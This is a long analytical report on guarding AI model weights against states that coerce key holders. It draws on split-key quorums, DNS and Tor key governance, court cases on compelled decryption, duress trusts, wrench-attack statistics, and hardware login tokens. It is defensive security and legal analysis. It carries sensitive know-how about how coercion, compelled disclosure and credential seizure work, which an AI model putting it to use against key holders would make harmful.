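A mailing-list post titled *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* called for moving one of the sites' HSMs to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. This would make it easier to keep signing the root if the US obstructed the work. But each facility has everything needed to use the key, so the move would also put a second state in a position to misuse it. For an AI developer, complete sets of equipment in two countries would be worse for secrecy than a single set.

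ICANN is now replacing the root key for the second time. IANA generated the new key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, relayed ICANN's announcement that the switch had gone as planned, despite reports of some affected systems (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated failures, including mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

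The change takes so long because machines all over the world have to receive the new key first. A developer could replace the master key to its weights much faster if holders came under pressure, because only its own systems depend on that key. ICANN's next key, due in 2027, is supposed to use an elliptic-curve method. ICANN may have to reconsider that plan, which it made before Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses that some cryptographers think affect elliptic curves.

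### Tor's directory authorities

The Tor network hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays run by volunteers. A small group of servers called directory authorities decides which relays belong to the network. The Tor Project's *Introducing Bastet, Our New Directory Authority* explains that trusted volunteers around the world run these servers, which vote every hour.

Under the Tor Project's specification, each directory authority has its own long-term identity key rather than sharing one with the others. It stores this key encrypted or offline and uses it to certify a signing key that lasts three to 12 months. A relay needs votes from a majority of the authorities to get on the list, which means at least five of nine, according to Nothing to Hide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health*. With *n* = 9 and *k* = 5, the placement rule allows each state to reach at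 most four authorities. A state that compels one operator may get that authority's complete key, but the key gives it only one vote.

The design has survived at least one serious break-in. In January 2010 the Tor Project disclosed that intruders had compromised two of its then seven authorities. Two were not a majority, and the project replaced both authorities' keys. The intruders were hackers, so the break-in did not test the design against governments with power over the operators.

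Tor's software contains a fixed list of the authorities. A 2018 mailing-list post, *Questions about Directory Authority Servers*, pointed out that the list is in code repositories controlled by a US corporation. A US order to change the list would bypass the authorities in other countries. The change might not stay secret, because the code is public. Copies of Tor already installed would also keep the old list until users updated them.

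An AI developer could use this method to approve release policies. Holders in different countries would each sign with their own key, and the key service would count the signatures. The company would have no key shares to refresh and could replace a holder by changing the list of holders, provided that change also needed a quorum. But signatures do not encrypt a file, so the stored weights would still need to be encrypted with a split key.

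### Telegram's split keys

The messaging service Telegram claims to have a system closer to what an AI developer would need. For over a decade, it has said in its privacy policy that it stores the encryption keys for users' data separately from the data, in several data centres in different jurisdictions, to keep local engineers and intruders from reading the data. It has also claimed that governments would need court orders from several jurisdictions to force it to give up any data. For years it reported disclosing "0 bytes" of user data to third parties.

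A user can open ordinary Telegram chats on a new phone within seconds, so the company's software must be able to use the keys automatically, wherever they are. An engineer with enough control over that software might not need consent from anyone in the other countries. Telegram describes where the keys are but not who can make the machines combine them, which matters more for resisting compulsion.

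French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, at an airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. He received preliminary charges over crimes committed on the platform and the company's failure to cooperate with investigators, and a judge barred him from leaving France. In September, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its policy had previously provided for this only for terror suspects. By Telegram's own figures, it fulfilled 14 American requests, affecting 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024, and 900, affecting 2,253 users, over the whole year.

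Disclosures rose quickly after the policy changed, which suggests that company policy had protected the phone numbers and addresses more than the location of any keys had. The phone numbers and addresses may never have been under the split-key scheme. These figures are not evidence that Telegram gave anyone the contents of messages or combined split keys for a government, and they don't show whether the scheme works as described. The arrest probably contributed to the change of policy, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

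If one executive can order every location to release its part of a key, he must be counted as all *n* holders under the placement rule. Any state that detains him then has a quorum, no matter how many countries the machines are in.

### AI developers and multinational projects

No frontier AI developer appears to have published an arrangement in which people in several countries hold shares of the key to its weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described approval systems that involve more than one person, but do not say that these people are in different countries. A developer may have such an arrangement and keep it secret, but it would then lose some of the benefit, because a state that does not know about the other holders may detain an engineer to find out what she can do. Publishing the quorum and the number of countries, without the holders' names, would probably do more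 to deter such a state than to help it.

Proposals for international AI projects focus more on who should govern a model than on who should hold its key. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a highly secure institution that would be supported by its member states and would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If such a consortium kept its weights and all its key-management equipment in one building, the host country would have the same advantage the US has over the DNS root key. Model splitting, which Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, would give each party more direct control but would be slower, as described earlier.

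Members of a consortium could instead split the key, but they would have to decide whether each of them gets a veto. Suppose there are three members, and each gives its part of the key to its own group of holders. If using the weights requires all three parts, any member can block the project. If two parts are enough, no single member can block it, but any two can use the weights without the third. A country that mainly fears misuse would prefer to require all three parts, while one that fears being cut off would prefer to require only two.

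A private developer's own government may object if key holders abroad can unlock the weights on their own or prevent others from unlocking them. In the 4-of-7 example, the four holders in the UK and Japan could unlock the weights without any American taking part. If they refused, the three Americans could not unlock them. A government that relied on the model for defence might not accept that.

### Delay, export controls and lost shares

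Holders in distant time zones take longer to act. Suppose the seven holders work from nine to five in Los Angeles, London and Tokyo. In winter, four of them are at work at the same time for only one hour a day, during late afternoon in Los Angeles and morning in Tokyo. Threshold decryption helps because the holders can contribute at different times. A request made at ten in the morning in Los Angeles would get three contributions at once and the fourth about six hours later, when Tokyo starts work. That delay is tolerable for opening an archived model, and it gives the holders some time to hear that a colleague has disappeared.

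Travel makes the delay much longer. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks DNS root key holders to be able to reach a US facility for an emergency ceremony, probably 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. They must keep a valid passport and, if they need one, a US visa. The US could keep foreign holders away by refusing them entry, without detaining anyone. An AI developer can avoid this by letting holders contribute from their own countries.

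Export law complicates placing key holders abroad, because American rules can require a licence to hand over a decryption key if the sender knows that this will release controlled technology. A single share reveals nothing about the key, so a company could argue that one foreign holder does not need a licence. The argument is weaker if the foreign holders can form a quorum by themselves. The rules for weights can also change quickly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued controls on exports of the most capable models' unpublished weights, then announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind them.

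Continued use also depends on where the encrypted file is stored. If the US seized the only copy, the four holders abroad would have valid shares but no file to decrypt. A second copy in another country would solve this, but export controls on weights would probably cover it, and the host state would then need only the key. An American developer may reasonably decide that it cannot keep operating against the wishes of its own government, and apply the continued-use condition only to other states.

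Shares can also be lost without state involvement. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held a DNS recovery share since 2010, died in 2021, and IANA lists his successor from 2022. IANA's procedure recommends that each recovery holder name an emergency contact, and requires yearly proof that the holder still has the share. An AI developer with seven holders would need to react faster. In the 4-of-7 example, losing one share in the UK or Japan leaves only three outside the US, so the US alone could stop the company from using the key. The company should issue new shares as soon as it learns of the loss, while it can still gather the four holders needed.

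## Legal orders that reach past a split key

Splitting a key stops a state from getting a model's weights by compelling any one holder. But the company employs the holders and can tell them all to use their shares of the key, so the state can serve its order on the company. If the company obeys, a quorum of holders decrypts the weights in the ordinary way, and the state receives them without bypassing any control.

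A state still finds it harder to compel a company than to compel one engineer. A company has lawyers, can appeal, and may hold out for months, whereas a detained person holds out for hours. A foreign state may also have no authority over the company beyond a local sales office. A split key therefore offers some protection by forcing the state to approach the company, though against the company's own government it may achieve little more than delay.

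### What a company controls

American courts can order a party to a lawsuit to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and subpoenas follow the same test. A company controls something if it can get it from whoever holds it. If five employees in five countries each keep one share of a master key at home and the company keeps none, it can still instruct any three of them to use their shares, because that is part of their jobs. A court would very probably find that the company controls the key.

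Courts disagree about how much power a company must have over the holder of documents before it can be ordered to produce them. Federal judges in New York often ask whether the company has the practical ability to get the documents. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether the company has a legal right to them. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), it refused to make the American member of an accounting network produce files held by the Swiss member, because the two were separate firms and the Swiss firm could lawfully refuse the American firm's requests.

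Foreign secrecy laws are a weaker obstacle. In the early 1980s, a grand jury in Florida demanded records from the Bank of Nova Scotia's branch in the Cayman Islands, where disclosing them could be a crime. An American court fined the bank $25,000 a day, totaling $1.825 million. The CLOUD Act of 2018 similarly requires online services to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it. By the same reasoning, an American company still controls key shares it has placed abroad if the holders follow its instructions.

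These rules mostly serve to gather evidence, and a government that wanted a model for its own use would need another legal power. In either case, a judge deciding whether the company can comply would probably look at what the company can make its employees do.

### Lavabit

In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Ladar Levison owned and ran. The user was almost certainly Edward Snowden, whose email address later appeared in a badly redacted court file.

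The Fourth Circuit's appeal ruling, *In re Under Seal* (2014), explains that Lavabit protected the connections of more than 400,000 users with only five pairs of keys. Anyone with the private keys could read every user's traffic. On 28 June a court ordered Lavabit to let the FBI record the user's login and addressing data, and to give any technical assistance "under the control of Lavabit" that the FBI needed to get the data unencrypted. Levison eventually let the FBI install its device but kept the keys, so the device picked up only encrypted traffic. He had offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he supplied.

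A judge then ordered Levison to surrender the keys by 2 August. Levison delivered 11 pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison handed over the keys and shut the service down.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt sanctions in April 2014, largely because Levison had not raised his legal objections in the lower court. The ruling is therefore a weak precedent. As the summary *Fourth Circuit upholds contempt against Lavabit* notes, the court did not decide whether the surveillance statute requires a company to disclose its encryption keys.

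Splitting the keys among five employees would not have put the keys outside the order, because Lavabit also controlled the employees' help. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) might have helped more, because Levison could then have argued that his equipment could decrypt one user's traffic but could not export the keys that protected everyone else's. The judge might have accepted this narrower help if Levison had offered it promptly.

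An AI developer could offer a similar compromise by letting the government use the model on the developer's own machines. That would satisfy a government that wants only the model's answers, but not one that wants to modify the model or use it unobserved.

### Apple and the FBI

After the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had a locked iPhone used by one of the attackers. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses, and it would run new system software only if Apple had signed it. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that removed the limits on guessing. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective.

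Apple refused, and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors replied that Apple could instead give the government its source code and signing key, and cited the Lavabit ruling. Some Apple engineers told *The New York Times* that they might refuse the work or resign. No higher court settled the question, because the government dropped the case in late March after the FBI got into the phone with outside help. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already ruled in a similar case that the All Writs Act gave the government no such power.

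An equivalent order would require an AI developer to write a program that copies the weights out and to have the key holders sign it. The attested machines described earlier would then release the data key to this program, as they would to any approved program. Requiring five signatures would not change the company's legal duty, but the company would have to find five people willing to sign. Employees can usually resign rather than carry out such an order. If too many key holders left at once, the company could no longer form a quorum, and the state would have to pursue the former employees one by one for their shares.

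### The UK's notices to Apple

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt that data even under a lawful order. The British government responded with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators.

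Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) describes this as apparent compliance with the notice, though its terms remain secret. American officials objected strongly. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and that Apple went back to court to challenge it.

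On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave judgment in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), on claims by Apple and by a group that includes Privacy International and Liberty. The tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to confirm for almost two years. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are likely to agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, users outside the UK could still turn the feature on.

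A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. A state can thus order a company that is unable to comply to develop the ability to do so. Parliament wrote the Act for communications and users' data, so a notice probably could not cover a developer's weights. But a government could pass a similar law for AI that forbids developers from adopting key schemes that would prevent the state from obtaining a model.

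Apple could design its products so that it had no access to the keys, because only its customers needed them. An AI developer needs the weights to run its product, so it can limit its access to them but cannot eliminate it.

The Act also forbids a company and its staff from disclosing a notice without permission. If the same secrecy applied to an order for weights, the company could not tell its foreign key holders why it wanted a decryption, so they would see a request with a vague or false justification. Key holders who refuse every request they cannot check would still provide some protection, even if they never learned of the order.

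### Outside key holders who may refuse

A developer can give some of the shares to outside holders, such as a foundation, an audit firm or a university in another country. When it counts how many holders each state can reach, it should also count the shares its own employees hold and keep that number below the quorum. If the quorum is 4 of 7, for example, three employees and four outsiders could hold one share each, and the company could not unlock the weights without at least one outsider's consent.

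The contract with the outsiders determines whether this makes a legal difference. If it requires them to act whenever the company asks, the company has a legal right to their help, and a court can order the company to use that right. If they may refuse, they resemble the Swiss accountants in the *Citric Acid* case. Judges who ask about practical ability would also look at how the outsiders have behaved. A record of approving every request within the hour would suggest that the company controls them in practice.

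A court could still order the company to ask the outsiders for their parts of the key, and it could directly order any outsider within its territory to provide one. If the company could replace outsiders who refused, the court could order it to do so. To prevent that, the company would have to give up the power to replace them. It would then depend on people who might become unreachable, quarrel with it or refuse for poor reasons.

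The arrangement also has to cover running models. If employees alone can approve the software on the serving machines, the company can comply with an order by changing that software, without using the outsiders' shares of the storage key. So outsiders would need a vote on release policies too, perhaps every few weeks. A commercial developer might accept this for an archived model or one it considers too dangerous to release, but probably not for its main product.

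### Which holders the British and Australian laws reach

The UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets authorities demand the key to encrypted material that they have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain. They generally need a judge's permission, and the demand must be made on grounds of national security, crime or the country's economic well-being. The last ground might cover an interest in a frontier model.

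The Act defines a key as any key, code, password, algorithm or other data whose use, "with or without other keys", allows access to the material or helps to make it readable. This definition covers one share of a split key. Someone who receives a notice can normally supply the readable material instead of the key. But if she cannot decrypt the material without a key she lacks, she must disclose any key she does have. A holder with one share out of five must therefore surrender it, although it reveals nothing by itself. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

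Keys that their owners use only to make electronic signatures are exempt. A holder who signs release policies is therefore safer from this demand than one whose share decrypts files.

The Act treats a person as possessing a key if somebody under that person's control has it, so a company possesses its employees' shares. When a company and its employee both possess a key, authorities should normally serve the notice on a senior officer of the company. They can serve the employee directly if special circumstances mean that serving the officer would defeat the notice's purpose. A company's promise to cancel a share as soon as it hears of a notice might be such a circumstance.

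A notice may also require secrecy, and breaching that requirement is punishable by up to five years in prison. The Act provides a defence if a warning came entirely from software designed to show that a key is no longer secure, and the recipient could not reasonably have stopped it. An automatic alarm might qualify, but an engineer who relied on this defence without legal advice would be taking a serious risk.

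Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies give compulsory notices to "designated communications providers". The definition includes a person who develops software likely to be used with an online service that has users in Australia. Programmers feared that "person" could mean an individual engineer, and that an agency might order her to alter a product without telling her employer. The Australian government answered that notices go to companies, and to individuals only if they are in business on their own. In 2020 James Renwick, then the official who reviewed Australia's security laws, recommended amending the definition to make this clear.

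An employee who is protected from those notices can still receive an order under section 3LA of the Crimes Act, which lets a magistrate order named people to help police get into a computer covered by a warrant. These people can include employees of the computer's owner and the computer's system administrators. The 2018 Act raised the maximum penalty for refusing from two years in prison to five, or ten when the investigation concerns a serious offence.

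### Wyoming's limit on compelled disclosure

Wyoming has taken the opposite approach. In February 2023 its legislature passed a bill to limit when courts can make people reveal private keys (31–0 in the Senate and 41–13 in the House). *Private Key Disclosure*, an essay by Blockchain Commons, which campaigned for the bill, prints a 2021 draft. Under that draft, nobody would have to produce a private key in a proceeding about a digital asset, or another interest or right the key gives access to, unless the matching public key was unavailable or could not supply the information needed.

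Blockchain Commons argues that forcing someone to disclose a key gives a court far more than it needs. The key may also control other assets or sign documents in the owner's name. Anyone who handles it can copy it without leaving a trace, and court staff have little experience protecting keys. If several people share control of an asset, disclosure can also harm people uninvolved in the case.

The draft would do little for model weights. It expressly allows a court to compel a person to produce the asset itself, as long as the person does not have to reveal the key. A judge could therefore leave every share with its holder and order the company to deliver the decrypted file. Its exception for cases where a public key cannot supply the information might also apply. A public key can show what a cryptocurrency account contains, but not what is in an encrypted model, and an AES master key has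 no public key. A state law also generally does not protect against a federal investigation.

### Inability as a defence

An engineer ordered to hand over the weights can surrender her share of the key and truthfully say that she can do no more. In American law, someone who disobeys a court order may be held in civil contempt and fined or jailed until she complies. Because these penalties are meant to make her comply, courts accept inability as a defence.

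Somebody has to prove the inability, and countries divide that burden differently.

| Proceeding | Who must show what |
|---|---|
| US civil contempt | The person under the order must show in detail why she cannot comply |
| Failing to disclose a key in the UK | If prosecutors prove that she once had the key, she must offer evidence that she no longer does, which they must then disprove |
| Refusing an Australian section 3LA order | Prosecutors must prove that she was capable of complying |

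The American rule is the hardest for an engineer to meet. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), she must explain "categorically and in detail" why she cannot comply. A developer can prepare for this by giving each holder a short signed statement that describes the quorum and what one share cannot do. Colleagues could testify to the same facts. The engineer may also have to show that she tried to comply, for example by filing a request that the other holders then refuse.

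In 2015 a federal court in Pennsylvania jailed Francis Rawls, a former police sergeant, for refusing to unlock two hard drives that investigators thought contained child abuse images. Rawls said he had forgotten the passwords, but the judge did not believe him. He stayed in jail for more than four years, until an appeals court ruled in 2020 that federal law limited such confinement to 18 months. Someone who holds one part of a split key can use records and witnesses to support her claim that she cannot comply alone, whereas nobody could inspect Rawls's memory.

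### A trust with a clause against duress

The defendants in *Affordable Media* had set up a trust that worked very much like a split key. Denyse and Michael Anderson sold investments by telephone for what turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, and their company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. Their trust was in the Cook Islands, and its trustees were the Andersons and a local firm, AsiaCiti. A court order against the trust's assets counted as an "event of duress", which automatically removed any trustee in that court's territory and left control with trustees elsewhere.

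In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a court order requiring the Andersons to bring home all foreign assets under their control, "jointly or singly". They faxed their co-trustee, AsiaCiti, an instruction to return the money. AsiaCiti declared an event of duress, removed them as trustees and refused. The Andersons told the judge that they could not comply. He jailed them in June and released them in December, although they were still in contempt.

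The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons had kept more control than they admitted. They were also the trust's "protectors", which let them appoint new trustees and certify that no event of duress had occurred. They had earlier drawn more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes. When the FTC revealed their role as protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which the judges took as a sign that they knew the role's powers.

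A rule that automatically suspends any key holder whom police detain is a kind of duress clause, and it will fail in court the same way if the holder or her employer can lift the suspension. Backup keys, emergency accounts and the right to appoint new holders give a developer powers like the protector's. The opinion cites a lawyer's advice to give protectors only negative powers, such as a veto, because a court cannot use those to bring money back from abroad. A developer could likewise let its executives block a decryption but not force one.

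The Andersons also argued that inability to comply is a complete defence even for people who brought it on themselves. The Ninth Circuit doubted this but left the question open. In 2002 the Eleventh Circuit held that inability is no defence for someone who created it. That case concerned Stephan Lawrence, a bankrupt trader with a trust in Mauritius, who spent about six years in jail. The practitioners' guide *Asset Protection for Professionals, Entrepreneurs & Investors* concludes from the two cases that courts will reject an impossibility defence when the impossibility is reactive and self-serving.

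An ordinary engineer is in a better legal position than the Andersons or Lawrence because she did not design the key scheme, gains nothing from it, and can point to its plain purpose of preventing theft. The executives who approved it face more legal risk, particularly if internal messages describe it as a way to defeat court orders. Splitting keys years before any dispute is a normal precaution, but a company that cancels a holder's share after learning of a valid order may be obstructing justice. The earlier advice to replace a detained colleague's share quickly is therefore safe to follow when kidnappers or a hostile foreign state are holding the colleague, but the company needs a lawyer's opinion before doing it in a country whose courts have power over it.

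The duress clause protected the money better than it protected the Andersons. According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, the $26.6 million judgment against them remains unpaid. The FTC sued the trustee in the Cook Islands and recovered $1.2 million in 2002. A split key could similarly protect the weights but leave an engineer in jail.

### The arrest of a Facebook executive

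On 1 March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, in São Paulo. A judge in the state of Sergipe wanted WhatsApp messages for a drug-trafficking investigation and had already imposed daily fines that rose to 1 million reais. Facebook owned WhatsApp but ran it separately, and Dzodan did not work for WhatsApp. WhatsApp said it could not provide information it did not have.

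A higher-court judge freed Dzodan the next day. In May the Sergipe judge ordered Brazil's telephone companies to block WhatsApp for 72 hours, and another court lifted the block after about a day.

Dzodan clearly could not comply with the order, but he was arrested anyway because the judge was using him to put pressure on the company. The judge could have used any senior employee in the country the same way, so a developer cannot protect its local staff simply by giving them no access. Brazil's independent higher court did matter, since in a country without one he could have stayed in prison much longer.

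### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

The best evidence on physical coercion for keys comes from people who hold cryptocurrency. A holder's private key controls the money, and a transfer, like the release of weights, is usually irreversible. Robbers threaten holders in person because that is easier than hacking. People in security call these robberies "wrench attacks", after a cartoon in which someone uses a $5 wrench to force a victim to reveal a password.

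Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of wrench attacks, *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024). They interviewed ten victims and experts, searched online forums and analysed 105 attacks reported in the press between 2014 and 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unknown. In 30 cases they demanded a key, a device or another means of access instead of a transfer. Technical expertise did not make victims safe. Five attacks involved corrupt police in India, Ukraine or Nigeria, who took victims to police stations and extorted them with false accusations.

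Wrench attacks have since become more common. The security firm CertiK verified 72 in 2025, up 75 percent from 2024 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*), and counted another 52 in the first half of 2026 (The Block, *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52*, 2026). CryptoSlate's *IRL crypto threats* (2026) adds that these counts probably include only a fraction of attacks, because fear of retaliation leads to underreporting.

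Meanwhile, attackers have become less successful. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that 67 percent of attempts ended in a payment in 2024, 49 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in the first half of 2026 (The Block, *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, 2026).

Chainalysis attributes the fall to attackers choosing victims badly, so it may not be due to split keys. Attackers in France, where a tax official allegedly sold files on wealthy holders, have become more numerous and less selective. The falling rate is therefore weak evidence of how a well-informed attacker would fare. Attacks rose while the chance of payment fell, which shows that failure does not quickly discourage others. Better evidence would come from comparing holders who could pay alone with holders who needed a second person, ideally with similar wealth and publicity.

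Attackers also increasingly seize somebody other than the holder. Chainalysis found that family members or acquaintances were the targets in about 25 to 30 percent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France, the share was more than 40 percent. These relatives and acquaintances usually have no key. In January 2025, kidnappers in France took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. The demand relied on the other co-founder's concern for Balland, so it could work even if Balland couldn't unlock anything himself.

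Unlike a robber, a government can hold someone openly for years, but it may fear a diplomatic dispute. It also wants one particular model and will research its target carefully, so robbers' success rates cannot predict its own.

### Whether provable inability deters coercion

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being visibly unable to give way can be a strength in bargaining. Shops apply this by posting signs that say staff cannot open the safe. A developer can do the same by publishing its quorum and having outside auditors confirm it. The Block reports that CertiK now similarly advises cryptocurrency holders to store large sums so that no one person can access or immediately transfer them.

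The argument depends on what the officers believe. Let *V* be the value of the weights to the state and *C* the cost of detaining an engineer, including the diplomatic damage. Let *b* be the probability, in the officers' judgement, that she can get the weights out, and *y* the chance that she gives in if she can. Detaining her for the weights is worthwhile if

*b* × *y* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose the weights are worth 100 times the cost of the detention, and there is an 80 percent chance that she would give in. The state then has reason to detain her if *b* is above 1.25 percent. If the weights are worth only twice the cost, *b* has to be above 62.5 percent. Published controls could easily persuade officers that success is unlikely, but could hardly persuade them that it is almost impossible, because they may suspect a forgotten backup or an emergency account. The argument is therefore much stronger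 for a model of modest value than for the best one in the world.

Officers who doubt the engineer may keep pressing her, so a company can help by giving them evidence they can check without relying on her word, such as an auditor's report. It can also let the other keyholders publicly confirm that her share alone cannot unlock the weights.

The hostage problem remains even if the officers believe every word. Let *h* be the chance that the company or its government gives up something for her release, and *W* the value of that concession to the state. Detention is then worthwhile if

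*b* × *y* × *V* + *h* × *W* > *C*.

If the cost is 10, the concession is worth 500 and the chance of getting it is 5 percent, the second term alone is 25, so the state has reason to detain her even when *b* is zero. Her lack of access does not affect this calculation, which depends on how much others would give to get her back.

If a split key requires outsiders in other countries to agree before anyone can unlock the weights, the company cannot quickly trade them for a detained employee, even if its executives want to. The state might still ask for money, the release of a prisoner or the withdrawal of a product. A company can announce in advance that it will never exchange weights for a person, but its staff and the employee's family would press it to break that promise, and the state would expect them to.

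## Hardware-bound credentials and clean travel devices

Officers who detain an engineer at an airport will probably search her luggage first. If her laptop is logged in to the company's systems, they can try to use it before anyone at home knows she is missing. A developer can prevent this by tying each login to a physical object that nobody can copy and keeping that object at home while its owner travels.

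A hardware login token alone is weak protection against a state, which can take it. It helps because only one copy exists, so a company can lock it in an office safe while an employee travels. With a password, the company can't be sure that they have left it behind.

### How a hardware login works

A hardware-bound credential is a login secret that a device creates internally and should never release. Most such credentials follow FIDO2, an open standard that the major browsers support. The device can be a small USB token or a security chip inside a laptop.

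When an engineer registers a token with her company's login server, the token generates a private key and a matching public key for that server only. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the server. Each later login then goes as follows:

1. The server sends a *challenge*, a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The engineer's browser makes a record, *c*, of the challenge and the web address it is connected to. It passes the address and a fingerprint of the record, *H*(*c*), to the token.
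3. The token looks for a private key that it created for that address, and stops if it has none.
4. The engineer types her PIN and touches the token. The token checks the PIN itself, so the server never receives it.
5. The token signs *a* ‖ *H*(*c*), where *a* is its own note of the site, the touch and the PIN check, and ‖ means that it joins the two pieces.
6. The server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that *c* contains its own address and the challenge it has just sent.

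A fake login page fails at the third step because its address differs from the real one. A recording of one login can't be reused for the next because each login uses a new challenge. A thief who copies the server's database gets only public keys. A caller who tricks the engineer into revealing her PIN still lacks the token.

These steps don't require the engineer's consent. The token detects a touch but cannot determine who touched it or whether the engineer was free to refuse.

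| What the state has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The PIN without the token | Nothing |
| The token without the PIN | Guess eight times before the token locks |
| The token and the PIN | Log in until the company disables the token |
| The engineer, under watch | Log in for as long as she cooperates and nobody notices |
| A copy of her session cookie | Continue her session until it expires, without the token |

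Eight guesses at a random six-digit PIN succeed eight times in a million, so officers are more likely to demand the PIN from her.

A session cookie is a small piece of data that a server gives the browser after a login, so that the user doesn't need the token for every page. Officers who copy it from an unlocked laptop may be able to continue the session on their own machine. Anthropic's hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts would limit the copied session to an hour. Some newer systems tie the session to a key in the laptop's security chip, which makes a copied cookie useless on another machine.

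Many phones and browsers store FIDO2 keys in the user's cloud account and copy them to all her devices. These synced keys protect against fake login pages as well as keys that stay on one token. But locking up a token achieves nothing if the engineer, or an officer with her cloud password, can restore the same key on a new phone. A company can prevent this by accepting only token models that do not export keys, and verifying each token's model through a statement signed with the manufacturer's key.

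Some tokens accept a fingerprint instead of a PIN, but a PIN is legally safer in the US, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026). Most courts that have considered the question treat revealing a passcode as testimony, which the Fifth Amendment protects. They are less likely to protect a fingerprint, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit accepted evidence from a phone that police had unlocked with a suspect's thumb. Protection for passcodes is also limited. In a 2023 case, the Fifth Circuit found that border agents had violated a man's rights by asking him to write down his password, but it still let prosecutors use the contents of his phone. Even if a court would exclude the evidence, that may not deter a state that wants the weights themselves.

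The weaknesses announced on 5 December may also affect these tokens, because the tokens commonly sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind Valsorda suspects is broken. If he is right, someone who obtained the public key from the company's server might be able to calculate the private key and log in while the token was still in the safe. The company would then have to replace its tokens.

### Binding the login to a laptop, a place and a time

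A login server can require a signature from the engineer's laptop as well as from her token. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five security levels for algorithmic insights to match those for weights. From the third level, companies would ban personal devices for AI research and check that each managed machine is encrypted and complies with company rules. Officers who seized only a token would then need the right laptop too. The laptop requirement adds little protection on a trip if the engineer carries both in one bag.

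A company can also refuse logins from abroad. The Australian law firm Maddocks does this by default, according to its *Overseas Travel Access Policy Process for Helpdesk*. Staff who want to use the firm's systems abroad must ask the helpdesk and get approval.

Servers usually infer a user's location from her IP address, which is unreliable. A phone roaming abroad often sends its data through its home operator, so a laptop using the phone's connection may appear to be in its home country. A state can achieve the same effect by renting a connection in San Francisco. Imitating a wired network that people can reach only from inside the company's building would be much harder.

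At the fourth of RAND's levels for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow remote work only from a few approved, fixed locations, so staff could not log in from a hotel even if the company's software allowed it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It requires every machine with a network path to protected information to be inside a hardened area, so a travelling laptop could not connect.

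Restricting logins to working hours gives less protection, because officers can wait until morning. The restriction is more useful if the server also checks the engineer's calendar and blocks her login at any hour while she is on leave.

### Suspending access before departure

Suppose an engineer lands abroad at eight on Friday evening, and her colleagues expect to hear from her at nine on Monday. Officers who detain her on arrival have 61 hours before anyone is likely to worry, far longer than they need to copy the weights over a fast connection. If the company cancels her credentials only after learning of the detention, it will probably act too late. Suspending them before she leaves means the company doesn't have to rely on noticing the detention.

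The suspension has to cover everything that works in the engineer's name, including her login, her power to approve colleagues' requests, her vote on release policies, any key share she holds, and programs that run under her account. Only someone else must be able to lift it, because if she could restore her own access with a phone call, an officer could force her to make that call.

A company also has to make sure enough key holders stay behind to form a quorum. If it needs three of five, two can attend the same conference, but a third would have to stay home.

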